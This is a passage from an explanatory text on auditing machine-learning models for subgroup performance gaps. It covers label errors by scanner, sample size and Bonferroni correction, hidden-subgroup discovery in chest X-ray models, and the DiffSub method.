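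The subgroups were defined either by scanner maker, which a network could identify perfectly from the images, or by a random split of the data into thirds, which it could not identify. The researchers set the cutoff for calling an image dense by allowing a 10% false positive rate on a separate validation set, once with correct validation labels and once with labels containing the same kind of error as the training data. The table gives the share of truly dense images in the affected subgroup that the network correctly classified as dense.

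| Subgroup with planted errors | Share of images | No planted errors | Correct validation labels | Biased validation labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random third | 33% | 91.6% | 91.0% | 82.6% |
| Fujifilm | 2.7% | 92.3% | 75.0% | 72.8% |
| GE | 8.3% | 91.4% | 78.0% | 72.6% |
| Hologic | 89.0% | 91.5% | 89.8% | 51.8% |

The validation labels mattered most when the errors affected Hologic, which supplied most of the images. Dense images wrongly labeled as less dense counted as false positives whenever the network correctly classified them as dense. To keep the apparent false positive rate at 10%, the researchers had to set a stricter cutoff, and the network then missed nearly half of the dense Hologic images. The actual false positive rate for Hologic was only 1.2%.

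Correct validation labels helped much less for Fujifilm and GE. The network had learned to give lower scores to dense images from the affected scanner, but the shared cutoff depended mostly on Hologic's images. A small group that a model can recognise may therefore need corrected training labels as well as a correct validation set. Testing whether knowing the scanner improves predictions would probably have shown little improvement, because the network could already distinguish the scanners.

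The researchers planted only one kind of error at one rate and assumed that the original labels were correct. They also studied scanners instead of demographic groups, but earlier research found that networks can identify patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays almost perfectly.

### Small groups and many comparisons

A test may find no difference because it included too few people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 70% accuracy, an auditor needs about 290 people in each group. Detecting a difference between 80% and 75% takes about 1,100 in each group. A confidence interval is more informative than "not significant" because it shows how large a difference is consistent with the data.

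Testing many groups makes false alarms more likely. If an auditor runs 20 independent tests at the .05 level and no real differences exist, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 20 would use a level of .0025. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%, but it raises the number of people needed to detect a 10-point difference from 290 to about 550 per group. An auditor therefore does better to choose a few groups in advance and treat anything found in a wider search as a lead to confirm with new data.

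Organisations often don't record race or other group characteristics, so auditors have to infer them, as Blattner and Nelson did from names and addresses. Even a low error rate can distort the results for a small group. If a group makes up 10% of the population and 5% of each group is assigned to the other, about a third of the people assigned to the small group belong to the large one, and a real gap in performance will look about a third smaller than it is. Mistakes that are related to the outcome can also create a gap where none exists.

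The recorded groups may also be the wrong ones to act on. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray model that worked better for one sex. Balancing the training data by sex did not help. Other researchers later found that men and women differed in how often their X-rays showed chest drains and heart monitor wires, which the model was using as signs of disease. When they balanced the test images by these objects, the model worked equally well for both sexes.

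Alloula and colleagues recreated this situation in four datasets of images and text. They made a misleading feature agree with the label for 95% of one group and 80% of another, then trained 306 models with different methods and group definitions. Some definitions led to worse results than no correction. The researchers conclude that a gap between two groups is not a sufficient reason to base the correction on those groups.

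### Searching for groups that nobody recorded

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, used an algorithm to find the groups. They trained a model to detect enlarged hearts in a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays, then sorted images into 15 clusters using the model's predictions and a description of each image from a separate network. They formed the clusters on one set of images and measured performance on another, with a Bonferroni correction. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the clusters, compared with 80% to 94% across groups defined by recorded facts such as sex, race and the angle of the X-ray.

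The comparison makes the search look somewhat better than it is, because the clusters depend partly on the model's predictions. In the least accurate cluster, the model labelled almost every heart as enlarged. It therefore correctly identified 98% of the enlarged hearts but only 2% of the normal ones, as any model would in a cluster made up of its positive predictions.

Other clusters were more informative. One consisted largely of men with a high body mass index, and the model detected only 10% of their enlarged hearts. Another contained many patients with pacemakers. Training the model to do better on that cluster raised its balanced accuracy for pacemaker patients from 70.0% to 73.2%, although only 200 test images had pacemaker labels. Several clusters matched no recorded characteristic, and Bissoto and colleagues do not claim to have found the cause of any gap.

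A cluster with poor accuracy could have any of the causes discussed here. DiffSub, the method in *Differential Subgroup Discovery* (Xu and Vreeken, 2026), searches more directly for differences in the relation between features and outcome. It looks for ranges of feature values within which two populations have very different outcomes. In a heart disease dataset, men had the disease more often than women overall, but the gap was wider at ages 45 to 55 and narrower at 56 to 62. DiffSub can also search for ranges where a gap disappears. It found similar rates of heart disease in men and women among younger people with high cholesterol and a high maximum heart rate.

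The search favours ranges that include many people from both populations. It also penalises ranges in which the features still predict the outcome. Without that penalty, it might select a wide age range in which the men happened to be older than the women, and a difference due to age would look like one due to sex. Xu and Vreeken show that when the features no longer predict the outcome within a range, the remaining difference can be interpreted causally, provided the assumed causal graph is correct. Both populations must also occur at every combination of feature values, which becomes less likely as the number of features grows.

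### The checks applied to groups A and B

The next table shows the results of these checks for the four versions of B in the earlier example with groups A and B. Loss is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and B's recorded outcomes on new records. The third column gives the part of the accuracy gap due to the relation between features and outcome, measured against recorded labels. The fourth gives the error of a rule trained on unlimited records from B alone, and the last shows what experts would find if they relabelled B's recorded negatives.

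| Group B | Loss without / with group terms | Gap due to the relation | B's own rule, error with unlimited records | Recorded negatives that are really positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature uninformative | .31 / .25 | 30 points | 50% | None |
| Relation reversed | .39 / .16 | 60 points | 20% | None |
| Half of positives recorded as negatives | .22 / .17 | 15 points | 25% | One third |
| Same relation as A, 20 records | .16 / .18 | None | 20% | None |

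Group terms reduce the loss in the first three versions, so someone using only that test would conclude that B needs a separate rule in all three. With only 20 records and no real difference, group terms make predictions slightly worse, because B's own rates are less reliable than the pooled ones. Splitting the gap adds little because both groups have the same mix of feature values, so any gap comes from the relation between features and outcome. The error of B's own rule shows that a separate rule would greatly improve accuracy in the reversed version, whereas the uninformative version requires another feature.

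The learning curve of a pooled model would be harder to interpret. In the reversed version, adding records from B leaves B's error at 80% until B has more records than A. The model's rule then reverses, as it does with reweighting, and the two groups' errors swap. Developers who plotted only B's error would think the new data had solved the problem.

With biased labels, the curve is misleading even for B. Once B has more than 2,400 records, the pooled rule predicts "no" for everyone. B's measured error then falls while its true error rises, as with a group-specific model. Relabelling just 30 of B's recorded negatives would probably reveal the bias, since about ten would be positive, compared with none in A.
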